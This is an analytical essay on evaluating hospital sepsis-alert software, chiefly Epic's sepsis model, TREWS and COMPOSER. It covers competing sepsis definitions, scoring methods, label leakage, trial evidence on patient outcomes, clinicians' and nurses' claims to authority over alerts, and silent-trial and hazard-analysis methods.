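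A coalition of medical societies argued that hospitals had given more antibiotics and fluids under SEP-1 but that deaths had not fallen. Brooks reports that the coalition wanted CMS to align its electronic sepsis measure with the Adult Sepsis Event, so that federal agencies would count the same thing. The American Hospital Association sent CMS similar concerns in June 2023, but in a letter that same month (CHEST, 2023), the American College of Chest Physicians strongly supported tying hospital payments to SEP-1.

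CMS went ahead and adopted SEP-1 into its Value-Based Purchasing Program from the 2026 fiscal year, according to AAMC's *CMS Releases FY 2024 IPPS Final Rule*. The program adjusts hospitals' payments based on their performance. The measure's developers gave the fullest reply on antibiotic overuse. In the National Quality Forum's *Voting Memo*, they accepted that measures can have unintended consequences but held to their position on severe sepsis.

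CMS had shown some doubts of its own, though. In a 2020 reply to a congressional committee, it indicated that it might prefer a simpler measure of outcomes, such as survival, according to Discoveries in Health Policy (2020). The societies welcomed its later plan for a sepsis mortality measure, Healthcare Finance News reported. Dutta and colleagues say the proposed measure builds on the Adult Sepsis Event. The patient group Sepsis Alliance wants CMS to keep SEP-1 alongside any new measures, because it is the only national check on whether patients get timely care. CMS has since added a measure of readmissions after sepsis, according to the hospital association AHA.

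If CMS bases part of a hospital's payment on SEP-1, the hospital has a reason to want alerts that match SEP-1, but Epic trained version 2 on Sepsis-3. The hospital's quality office and its researchers could test the same software and reach different conclusions while each using the right standard for their work.

### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

A patient who stays in hospital for four days receives nearly 400 scores from the model. A researcher can evaluate the stay as a whole, by checking whether any score crossed the threshold before sepsis began, or evaluate each score separately, by checking whether sepsis followed within a set time.

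Wong and colleagues did both for 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Georgia and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Each site had retrained version 2 on its own patients and was already using it for alerts. To make the sites comparable, the team set each site's threshold so that it flagged 60% of the encounters with sepsis.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
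|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score giving 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV per prediction, sepsis within 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| PPV per prediction, sepsis at any time in the stay | 13% | 26% | 14% | 24% |

At Michigan, about one flagged patient in eight developed sepsis, but only one high score in 69 came within four hours of its onset. The four-hour limit seems to explain this drop better than the switch from counting patients to counting predictions. When the team counted a high score as correct if sepsis followed at any time in the stay, Michigan's PPV went back up to 13%. A nurse deciding whether to call a doctor now needs to know the four-hour figure. The whole-stay figure is more relevant to a team that keeps a list of patients to watch, a use that Wong and colleagues suggest.

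*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found the same effect with version 1 in two Houston county emergency departments over a year. Alerts appeared in 7,183 encounters. The PPV was 7.6% if sepsis had to follow within six hours and 31.4% if it could occur at any point in the visit. The higher figure counts as correct even alerts that came too late to be useful warnings. In half of the encounters with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after sepsis had begun.

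The thresholds in the table matter to any hospital that copies its settings from another. Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of version 2. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to reach 60% sensitivity, so a threshold of 25 would catch less than 60% of patients with sepsis there, but more than 60% at Emory. Some of the variation probably comes from local retraining, which changes what a given score means, and some from differences between patients. Michigan and OHSU contributed only large referral centres, with sicker patients and more sepsis, and the model ranked patients less well there. The University of Michigan's earlier *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported a similar pattern for version 1. Across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

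The 60% sensitivity figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard version 2's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Excluding them is reasonable for judging the scores that hospitals are meant to use. But if a hospital counts them as missed, since they had sepsis and got no usable warning, sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

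*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of scoring on the same 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, using version 2 without local training. The model had an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for each true one when scored per patient, but an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for each true one when scored per prediction.

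They attribute the difference to the per-patient method, which picks scores with hindsight. For patients who developed sepsis, it takes the highest score from the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score from the whole stay. Ward staff don't know in advance which eight hours will matter. The method also leaves out any earlier false alarms for patients who later developed sepsis. It could also lower a model's measured performance, since a patient who stays two weeks without sepsis has two weeks to produce one stray high score. At Tufts, however, the median stay without sepsis was under five hours, so most of these patients had little time to produce one.

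The 0.62 is well below the per-prediction AUROCs in the other two studies, which were 0.75 to 0.86 at the four health systems (within four hours) and 0.84 at Mass General Brigham (within eight). The lack of local training may account for part of the gap, but the method may account for more. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, so they compared only patients who had been in hospital equally long. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis began in the first 12 hours, and scores were also highest just after arrival. Pooling all hours can therefore raise a model's AUROC just because it scores new arrivals higher than everyone else, and an hour-by-hour comparison removes this effect.

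Tuttle and colleagues also simulated muting, in which an alert silences any further alerts for eight hours, and the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis had silenced the alerts that would have mattered. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing, which greatly reduced the number of alerts in their own simulation. The two findings are compatible because muting spares staff many interruptions but also makes the remaining alerts a poorer guide to who is about to become ill. How much harm that does depends on what staff did after the first alert. If a nurse was already watching the patient closely, silencing a second alert may not have mattered.

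### Before or after the doctor acts

Kamran and colleagues found that version 1 owed most of its accuracy to scores from after clinicians had begun to act, a problem called label leakage. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign of treatment, instead of all scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The PPV was then 5%, and 4.9% of all the patients had sepsis, so an alert was almost no help in identifying patients at higher risk.

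With a cut-off at the first order for fluids, the AUROC fell only slightly, to 0.61, but at the first blood culture it dropped to 0.53. Doctors often order a blood culture when they already suspect a serious infection. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the data probably encoded this suspicion, "perhaps unintentionally".

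An earlier cut-off also makes the task harder for any model, because less is known about the patient. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when treatment began, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. With the earlier cut-off, AUROC fell by 0.15 for Epic's model and by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51) for the comparison model. On a rough reading, more than half of the drop for Epic's model came from having to predict earlier, and the rest from its reliance on what clinicians did. Even so, version 1 would not have given hospitals early warnings.

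SEP-1 may make this problem worse by speeding up treatment, which leaves less time for software to identify patients before clinicians do. Kamran and colleagues point out that the measure gives American hospitals an incentive to treat early, and in their data the median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria.

In response, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings and published positive effects on patients. Such effects would matter more than any AUROC, but the evidence for them is thin. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that Epic's model improved outcomes. It compared patients before and after a hospital introduced version 1 alerts, and the odds of dying in hospital with sepsis were 44% lower afterwards.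 However, its researchers identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital that starts looking harder for sepsis will also find milder cases, which can lower the death rate among its recorded sepsis patients even if no lives are saved.

Version 2 has done better than version 1 on timing. Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off to the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, and the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each site, to between 0.80 and 0.90. At Michigan, version 2 scored 0.80, where version 1 had scored 0.47. The two Michigan tests used different definitions of sepsis and different patients, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks, but those differences are unlikely to explain all of it. Version 2's alerts were also live during the study and may have led staff to order cultures and antibiotics. Because those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, the alerts could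 have helped make the model's predictions come true. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch to version 2, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

The silent test at Mass General Brigham avoided that complication but had a different one. Dutta and colleagues reported no loss of performance under Sepsis-3 when they left out everything after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But their Sepsis-3 analysis already stopped at the first culture or antibiotic, so this removed little. It did not stop at lactate orders, and when the researchers cut the data off at the first of these, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The precision-recall area also rose, from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that the restriction changed which patients they were comparing. The 0.75 is therefore hard to interpret, but it gives some reason to doubt their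 conclusion that performance held up before clinicians recognised sepsis.

A model can warn of sepsis before Sepsis-3 onset and still be slower than a doctor, so its warning may come too late to help. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read accounts of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At Emory, version 2's correct alerts came a median of 1.9 hours before onset. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner in a written case than on a busy ward, so the 7.0-hour figure could overstate how early they would act in practice.

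### Which of these disputes can data settle?

More data can settle some of these disagreements. For example, Wong and colleagues ran both versions of the model on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis. AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 and from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2, and version 2 was better at every site and every threshold. A hospital can also find out how many alerts a threshold would produce on its own wards by running the model silently for a few months. A randomised trial could determine whether version 2 saves lives, but none of the three 2026 studies was designed to do so.

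The choice of definition is different because it depends on the definition's purpose. Somebody tracking sepsis rates over ten years would be right to prefer the Adult Sepsis Event, even though it is useless for deciding whom to treat tonight. A larger study would not show that this person or a bedside researcher using Sepsis-3 was mistaken, but it could show that a definition does its own job badly, for instance by comparing it with physicians' chart reviews.

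Decisions about false alarms involve both facts and values, and decision curve analysis, which Dutta and colleagues also used, keeps the two apart. Staff first choose a probability p, the lowest chance of sepsis at which they would think a patient worth assessing. The net benefit of the alerts is then

net benefit = true alerts − false alerts × p/(1 − p)

Staff who would assess a patient once the chance of sepsis reaches 5% are treating one missed case as equal to 19 needless assessments, because the odds at 5% are 1 to 19. Mass General Brigham had 24 true and 187 false alerts per 1,000 encounters, so the net benefit for these staff is 24 − 187/19, or about 14, equivalent to finding 14 cases with no false alarms. For staff who would assess only from 10%, it falls to about 3. At 15%, it is about −9, so those staff would do better with no alerts than with these, though a higher alert threshold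 might suit them.

The 24 and the 187 come from the study, but staff have to choose p, and they could reasonably choose different values. On a ward with one nurse for eight patients, each needless assessment takes time from another patient, so staff might set p high. A well-staffed emergency department could set it lower. Dutta and colleagues found that version 2 was worth using only when p was low.

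## On what grounds do clinicians claim the last word?

Clinicians seem the right people to choose p. They examine the patient, and if the patient dies, they answer to the family and perhaps later to a court. They also judge an alert by whether patients do better with it than without it, which AUROC does not measure. A model that ranks patients very well but changes nothing on the ward fails that test. Few sepsis models have been tested this way. Of the 11 studies of machine-learning alerts in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, only three looked beyond diagnostic accuracy at what happened in real care.

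*AI enters the exam room* (Schellmann, 2026) reports a case that shows why clinicians want the final say. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping out in an emergency department when the hospital's AI system flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse, following protocol, told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing and the fluid might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

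The case is slightly weaker evidence for clinicians' authority than it seems. A medical record can show that a patient is on dialysis, so a better alert might have taken that into account. Schellmann does not report whether the woman had sepsis. If she did, the alert was correct, and the danger came from a protocol that turned a warning into an order. The argument was also between two nurses, and a doctor ended it, so saying that clinicians should have the last word leaves open which clinician should have it.

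### Do patients do better?

The best-known evidence that an alert can save lives comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. It uses patterns of risk learned from past patients' records and prompts a doctor or other provider to confirm or reject each alert. Adams and colleagues published the main outcome study in 2022, and *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and results. The system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Among the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before anyone gave antibiotics, Adams and colleagues compared those whose alert a provider confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjustment, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the promptly confirmed group, a relative reduction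 of 18.7%. According to the American Medical Association, the first antibiotic order for patients in that group also came nearly two hours sooner.

That comparison included only patients TREWS had flagged, so it compares fast responses with slow or absent ones, not TREWS with no TREWS. Patients were also not randomly assigned to a fast or slow response. A doctor may confirm an alert at once when a patient has a fever, a cough and falling blood pressure, but hesitate over a confused patient with heart failure and no fever. If patients like the second are more likely to die anyway, prompt confirmation will be associated with lower mortality even if it has no effect.

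Suppose 1,000 flagged patients have sepsis. Half have a clear clinical picture and half have an unclear one. 10% of the clear cases and 20% of the unclear ones die no matter how fast anyone responds. Doctors promptly confirm 80% of the clear cases and 40% of the unclear ones.

| | Confirmed within 3 hours | Not confirmed within 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Clear picture | 400 patients, 40 deaths | 100 patients, 10 deaths |
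| Muddled picture | 200 patients, 40 deaths | 300 patients, 60 deaths |
| Total | 600 patients, 80 deaths (13.3%) | 400 patients, 70 deaths (17.5%) |

The death rate is 24% lower in the confirmed group, though speed made no difference to anyone. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were, but this removes only the part of such a gap that the records can show. Taj and colleagues name diagnostic clarity, the course of the illness and staffing as possible confounders, and rate the study at serious risk of bias. Bias could also hide some of the benefit, since staff may hurry to the sickest patients. This is awkward for clinicians, because if they are right that much of what matters about a patient never reaches the record, no adjustment based on the record can be complete.

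If the association were causal, some patients would have died because a doctor or nurse was slow to agree with software that was right, which would count against giving clinicians the last word. Popular Science points out that Suchi Saria, who led the research, is chief executive of the company developing TREWS.

The designers of COMPOSER, a deep-learning sepsis-prediction model at the University of California San Diego, had it label a patient "indeterminate" when the data look too different from its training data, to reduce false alarms. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before two emergency departments switched the model on with 1,152 from the 145 days after. They reported a 17% relative fall in deaths.

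The recorded death rate fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, a relative drop of 8%. The 17% figure comes from comparing 9.5% with 11.4%, the rate a statistical model predicted for those months if the hospital had not switched COMPOSER on. That prediction allowed for factors such as the season and how ill the patients were, and it may be right, but the lower end of its 95% interval was 9.8%, only just above the actual rate. The team credits the alert with 22 extra survivors. About nine of these correspond to the recorded fall, and the other 13 to a predicted rise in deaths that did not happen. No comparable department went without the alert in those months, so there was no control group to check the prediction against. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two sites, and the researchers did not examine what happened to patients who set off the alert without having sepsis.

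Boussina and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism. They sent the alert to nurses because an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients and not open the right chart in time. Nurses chose "Will Notify MD Immediately" for more than half of the alerts, and those patients got antibiotics sooner than others. But a nurse presumably picks that option when the patient looks infected, so this comparison has the TREWS problem on a smaller scale.

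### What the randomised trials found

Random assignment removes this problem, and the MetroHealth trial of version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model is the cleanest example. Taj and colleagues rate it at low risk of bias. Emergency patients with sepsis got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 without it. Over the next 28 days, they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital with the alert and 22.5 without it. The same model had an AUROC of only 0.63 at Michigan. The trial is among the best support for the clinicians' view that a model's accuracy is not enough to establish whether it is useful. But the trial was small, and the alert also went to pharmacists, who might have done as well with a much cruder rule.

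Other trials have found smaller benefits. In a Thai emergency department, 68.4% of septic patients were treated within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with 60.1% with an older rule-based alert, but the median time to antibiotics only fell from 50 minutes to 46. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, includes a trial by Scott and colleagues in which sites switched on an alert for septic shock in random order. The rate of early treatment was 39.0% with the alert and 38.9% without it, and the alert had no material effect on shock or on the time to antibiotics.

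Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025), in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, pooled seven randomised trials of sepsis alerts of any type, with 3,409 patients. The odds of death were 16% lower with an alert, but the 95% interval ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. Patients received antibiotics about five minutes sooner. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend screening and that guidelines should be reconsidered. A 2024 meta-analysis, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, was not limited to randomised trials and found a 19% lower risk of death, with an interval of 9% to 29%. The two central estimates are close, but the trials are too small to rule out no effect, and confounding may have inflated the more precise estimate from the larger literature.

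SCREEN, by far the largest trial, tested a fixed rule rather than AI (Arabi and colleagues, 2025). The rule raises an alert when a patient shows two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* gives the results for 60,055 admissions at five Saudi hospitals. The rule first ran silently on every ward, and groups of wards then switched to visible alerts in random order until all had them. In-hospital deaths within 90 days were 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without, but after adjustment the risk of death was 15% lower with the alerts.

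Both results can be correct. Every ward moved from silent to visible alerts, so the patients with visible alerts tended to come later, when the pandemic was under way. At admission, 11.8% of them had a Covid diagnosis, compared with 5.2% of the patients with silent alerts. An equal death rate among sicker patients is an improvement, if the statistical model has correctly separated the effect of the alert from that of the pandemic. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality* criticised the journal article for concluding that screening reduced deaths without mentioning the crude difference.

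SCREEN also found possible harms that counting correct alerts would have missed. When staff could see the alerts, there were more resuscitation calls, more new kidney replacement therapy and more cases of *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on. Among patients who triggered an alert, 14.4% got intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert and 6.8% when they could not.

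A more recent trial, *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026), was instead designed to test whether rapid feedback from a large language model improves physicians' compliance with SEP-1. Physicians who think SEP-1 leads to needless antibiotics and fluids would not accept better compliance as proof of better care.

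By the clinicians' own test, sepsis alerts can speed up treatment in some hospitals, but nobody has convincingly shown that AI alerts save lives. Taj and colleagues think the benefit depends as much on who receives an alert and what they do with it as on how well the model distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it.

### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

The most detailed account of that work comes from Duke University's hospital system. In 2016, according to Sendak and other members of the project, hospital leaders assembled a team of statisticians, data scientists, engineers and clinicians, who built a deep-learning system called Sepsis Watch. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins studied how the emergency department began using it. They found that it disrupted the way staff worked together, and that the hospital's rapid response nurses did most of the work of repairing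 that disruption.

These nurses had to pass the system's warnings on to doctors, who sometimes responded with indifference or suspicion. When a doctor asked why the system had flagged a patient, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, said in WIRED's report *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. The nurses were telling higher-ranking doctors to look again at a patient without being able to give a clinical reason. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes how they managed this by using what they knew of the team's schedules and taking care over how they presented a risk score. Elish and Watkins call this emotional labour and argue that hospitals undervalue it because they credit innovation to the people who build a system.

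In Abbott's terms this is subordination, because the doctors still made the decisions after the nurses had made the alert credible. Sepsis Watch shows how an alert comes to be used, but not whether it helps patients. According to Boussina and colleagues, nobody had reported its effect on patients' outcomes by early 2024.

Clinicians can also reject an alert for coming at the wrong time. *Tempo* (2025) describes two successive sepsis tools at another health system. The first detected patients who already showed signs of severe sepsis, and staff found it redundant because they were already monitoring or treating most of those patients. Its developers then built one that predicted sepsis before it was obvious. Staff liked that tool even less and changed their care less often, perhaps because the patients looked stable when the alert arrived and nobody had decided what to do about a stable patient.

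After feedback from clinicians, the TREWS team dealt with this by making the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, so that a doctor would have something to verify (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022, *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*). Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the system's alerts, whereas users of most systems respond to between 6% and 45%. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 article that argues the clinicians' case, credits this kind of collaboration for much of TREWS's success and contrasts it with one large health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of Epic's alerts. That reading is plausible, but waiting until a doctor can confirm an alert gives up some of the warning time.

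### What nurses object to

Nurses' unions have taken up complaints like Hart's. Schellmann interviewed Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health and a representative of the California Nurses Association, about the BioButton, a sensor that patients wore on the chest. The hospital introduced it in a bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. Beebe had asked for a formal discussion with management beforehand, as the union's contract allowed. Managers told the nurses that the device could help catch haemorrhagic strokes early. Beebe objected that it tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing, which change late in such a stroke, whereas a nurse would look for slurred speech, poor balance or difficulty in waking the patient. Once the device was in use, she found its alerts vague. The hospital dropped it after about a year, saying it offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

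Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, objects to losing control of his time. He estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, but hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one, which takes nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser says decisions remain with its care teams. Both accounts may be accurate, because nurses can decide what an alert means even if they must respond to every one.

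In New York, members of the state nurses' association rallied at City Hall in November 2025 and told a council committee that private hospitals were spending on AI while their wards were short of staff. The argument is fair, even though the union bargains over staffing and has an obvious interest in making it. When a hospital installs an alert and cuts staff, each false alarm takes up a larger share of the remaining staff's time.

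The nurses Schellmann interviewed said they were not against technology and would welcome tools that hospitals had properly validated. They wanted to treat an alert as a reason to look at the patient, not as an instruction. Some physicians agree with them. Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, had doctors but no nurses on his team until the chief nursing officer objected. He now advises that "if the doctor and nurse disagree, believe the nurse".

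### Boundary work among radiologists

A sepsis alert raises one of many suspicions a doctor might have, while image-reading software does what most people think of as a radiologist's job. The radiologists Lombi and Rossero interviewed set themselves apart from the software by stressing that they were physicians whose knowledge went beyond reading images. They also presented skill in using AI as something that could distinguish them from other doctors. The two descriptions are compatible, and each is suited to a particular rival, as Tyndall's descriptions of science were.

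Position also matters. In the study by Scarbrough and colleagues, front-line radiology staff were the ones who tended to see an intrusion. People seem to defend a boundary hardest where the software would take over something they now control.

The 20 doctors and nurses whom Henry and colleagues interviewed about TREWS made a similar distinction, but more calmly. "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see," an emergency physician said. They saw TREWS as a second pair of eyes and kept the diagnosis for themselves. But several worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients, or that regulators would use such systems to impose standard care where a clinician disagreed. The interviewees may have been calmer partly because the system left the diagnosis to them and its developers were willing to adjust it. The interviews took place at a single hospital, and the research team included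 people who had built the system.

Researchers could test whether clinicians see something the software can't. They could ask nurses to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis before seeing the software's score, then check whether the estimate and the score together predict sepsis better than the score alone. If they do, the nurses' claim is more than an effort to protect their professional authority.

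### What the bedside cannot show

The objection to all this is that a clinician sees one patient at a time and cannot observe an error rate. COMPOSER gave each nurse an average of 1.65 alerts a month, or about 20 a year. With a PPV of about 20%, about four of those would be correct. If the model deteriorated to a PPV of 10%, about two would be. But by chance alone, a nurse would get two or fewer correct alerts in about one year in five at the higher PPV, and four or more in about one year in eight at the lower one. A nurse therefore could not reliably tell from experience whether the model had deteriorated.

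Doctors would find it even harder to judge the effect on deaths. A doctor who treats 50 septic patients a year would expect between five and six deaths at the rate predicted for San Diego without COMPOSER, and between four and five at the rate observed with it. Doctors may not notice the cases the system misses, because no alert fires.

Mitchell's complaint shows how far the two views can differ. If half of all alerts are false, a nurse with sicker patients waiting has good reason to be annoyed. Yet at Mass General Brigham, version 2 of Epic's model never reached a PPV above 50% at any threshold, so Mitchell's alerts are unusually accurate for sepsis software. Escobar and colleagues (2020) studied a system at 19 hospitals in which remote nurses reviewed risk scores and passed concerns to rapid response teams. Taj and colleagues report that the system was associated with about three fewer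 deaths per 1,000 eligible patients. The study was not randomised, so that figure may be too high, but even if it is right, nobody on a ward would notice a difference that small.

Clinicians' trust in an alert can also rest on very little evidence. Some of the clinicians Henry and colleagues interviewed said they might act on an early warning if they had once seen a patient develop sepsis after someone dismissed the alert. One memorable case shows almost nothing about how often the alert is right. Clinicians also make mistakes that they do not notice. In the 2021 Michigan study, about a third of septic patients did not receive timely antibiotics.

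One reply is that the medical profession does have a claim to authority, because physicians ran many of the trials described above and helped to expose the weaknesses of Epic's first model. That is true, but it supports the authority of clinical researchers, who work with the same kind of data as engineers, rather than that of clinicians at the bedside, so it does not help Hart and Beebe.

Clinicians have a better argument, which is that an error rate does not settle what to do for the patient in front of them. Hart did not need to know the alert's positive predictive value to see that fluids could harm a woman whose kidneys were failing. One such case can show that a protocol is unsafe, and can reveal a failure nobody had thought to count, but it cannot show that the alert does more harm than good overall. The argument therefore supports a clinician's right to refuse in an individual case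 and a hospital's duty to investigate refusals. It gives much less support to a ward that wants to switch off an alert because it seems to be wrong too often.

To justify their claim to the last word, clinicians would need to have their overrides checked. In two years of data from five hospitals, they confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated. This figure measures how often they agreed with the system, not how often they were right to disagree. Someone else would have to review the other 62% to find out how many of those patients had sepsis.

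## On what grounds do engineers claim it, and which engineers?

A hospital's data scientists could do that review, because they can look up every alert, every override and what later happened to each patient. Engineers base their claim to authority largely on this ability to count things that nobody on a ward can see. But the people who test hospital software come from two traditions that define "safe" differently. Machine-learning evaluators treat safety as measured performance, so they ask how often a model is right on data that represent its future patients. Safety engineers, whose methods developed in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, treat it as a property of the software, the people and the procedures together. They ask how that combination could injure someone and what would prevent it. A safety engineer would therefore be alarmed by an accurate sepsis alert that goes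 to a phone nobody carries at weekends, even though the alert would satisfy a machine-learning evaluator.

### A silent trial, step by step

Developers' figures are often better than a hospital can expect. Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming sepsis management*, list an AUROC of 0.97 for TREWS on internal data and 0.88 in prospective use. Before any patient depends on the model, a hospital can get its own figure by running a silent trial (also called shadow mode), in which the model scores live patients but clinicians never see the scores. *AI as an intervention* recommends such trials because they show how a model performs in conditions unlike those it was trained on, without affecting care. Mass General Brigham tested version 2 of the Epic model this way, and the results varied greatly with the definition of sepsis.

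Dutta and colleagues first trained the model locally, on their hospital's encounters from January to May 2023. Epic had already fixed the model's structure, its inputs and the settings that govern how it learns. The team matched each input to a field in the hospital's records, a step where errors can easily enter, for example if a laboratory field uses different units. Where the record had no entry for oxygen, they assumed the patient was breathing ordinary air, and they left the other blanks for the model to handle.

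The hidden scoring then ran for 24 weeks. Afterwards, the team used database queries to identify which patients had developed sepsis, and checked the queries against only 35 randomly chosen patient records. Even if the queries were right about all 35, their true error rate could be as high as about 8%, which is higher than the share of encounters that involved sepsis (under 3% by any of the three definitions).

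Dutta and colleagues set three rules in advance for choosing the threshold: catch at least 80% of cases, keep at least 15% of alerts correct, or find the best balance between sensitivity and specificity. Setting the rules early makes it harder to pick whichever threshold looks best afterwards. The balanced rule gave a threshold of 9 under Sepsis-3, which 21% of encounters reached, or about 250 a day across the nine hospitals and 28 at each. A silent trial can measure this number, but not whether staff would have time to assess 28 more patients a day.

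A hospital also needs to know whether the scores match patients' actual risk. A model is well calibrated if, among patients it gives a 10% risk, about 10% develop the condition. Version 2's scores run from 0 to 100, but they are not percentages, and a nurse who read a score of 60 as a 60% risk would be badly misled. When the researchers rescaled the scores and compared them with how often Sepsis-3 followed, the average gap was about 5 percentage points, larger than the overall 2.9% rate of sepsis.

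The team then checked subgroups. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients, and 0.90 for women and 0.88 for men. It varied more by location. For individual scores over the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is seriously ill and patients are harder to rank. Even when two groups have similar AUROCs, the model may miss more septic patients in one of them. If one group's scores all run a few points lower, the model may rank patients within that group just as well, but fewer of its septic patients may reach a shared threshold. A hospital therefore also needs to know each group's sensitivity at the threshold it will use.

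Finally, the researchers looked for drift, a change in performance as patients, equipment or working habits change. They calculated the AUROC for each week and found no drift. Across all nine hospitals there were about 243 sepsis cases a week, enough to notice a large fall. The two smallest hospitals had only about four a week between them, so the model could have deteriorated badly there without anyone noticing. The trial also ended in August and did not include a winter, when respiratory infections are most common.

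Evaluators have no agreed way to run silent trials or monitor a system after launch. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, who found that silent trials varied widely in terminology and reporting and that no formal guidance existed. Monitoring after launch is even less developed. According to *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, Khan and colleagues found that 84% of the frameworks they reviewed for introducing clinical AI covered planning, but only 24% covered improvement after deployment. Many reviews recommend watching for drift without specifying how large a fall in performance should lead a hospital to switch the model off.

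### Working from the harm backwards

A safety engineer and an evaluator would approach the blank oxygen field differently. Assuming that a blank means ordinary air is probably right for most patients, so an evaluator measuring the average effect may find that it barely changes the AUROC. But if a nurse has put an oxygen mask on someone and not yet recorded it, the model will rate that patient as healthier than they are, and a safety engineer would ask which patients could die because of the assumption.

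Engineers assess safety systematically through hazard analysis. Manufacturers of medical devices usually follow ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The manufacturer has to identify hazards in normal use and foreseeable misuse, estimate each risk, reduce it, check that the reduction worked and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk, so manufacturers set their own criteria. If they can't practicably reduce a remaining risk further, they can weigh it against the medical benefit.

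Suppose a septic patient's first blood sample clots in the emergency department, and the laboratory needs another, so the blood count is two hours late. Version 2 accepts missing values. Tree-based models commonly do this by learning, at each branch, which way to send a patient with no result. In past records, many patients without a blood count were probably people whose doctors saw no need for one. The model may therefore associate a missing count with good health and give this patient a low score. Epic's advice to disregard scores without a blood count covers only the first hour. In the second hour, no alert appears, the nurse is reassured, and the patient gets antibiotics late.

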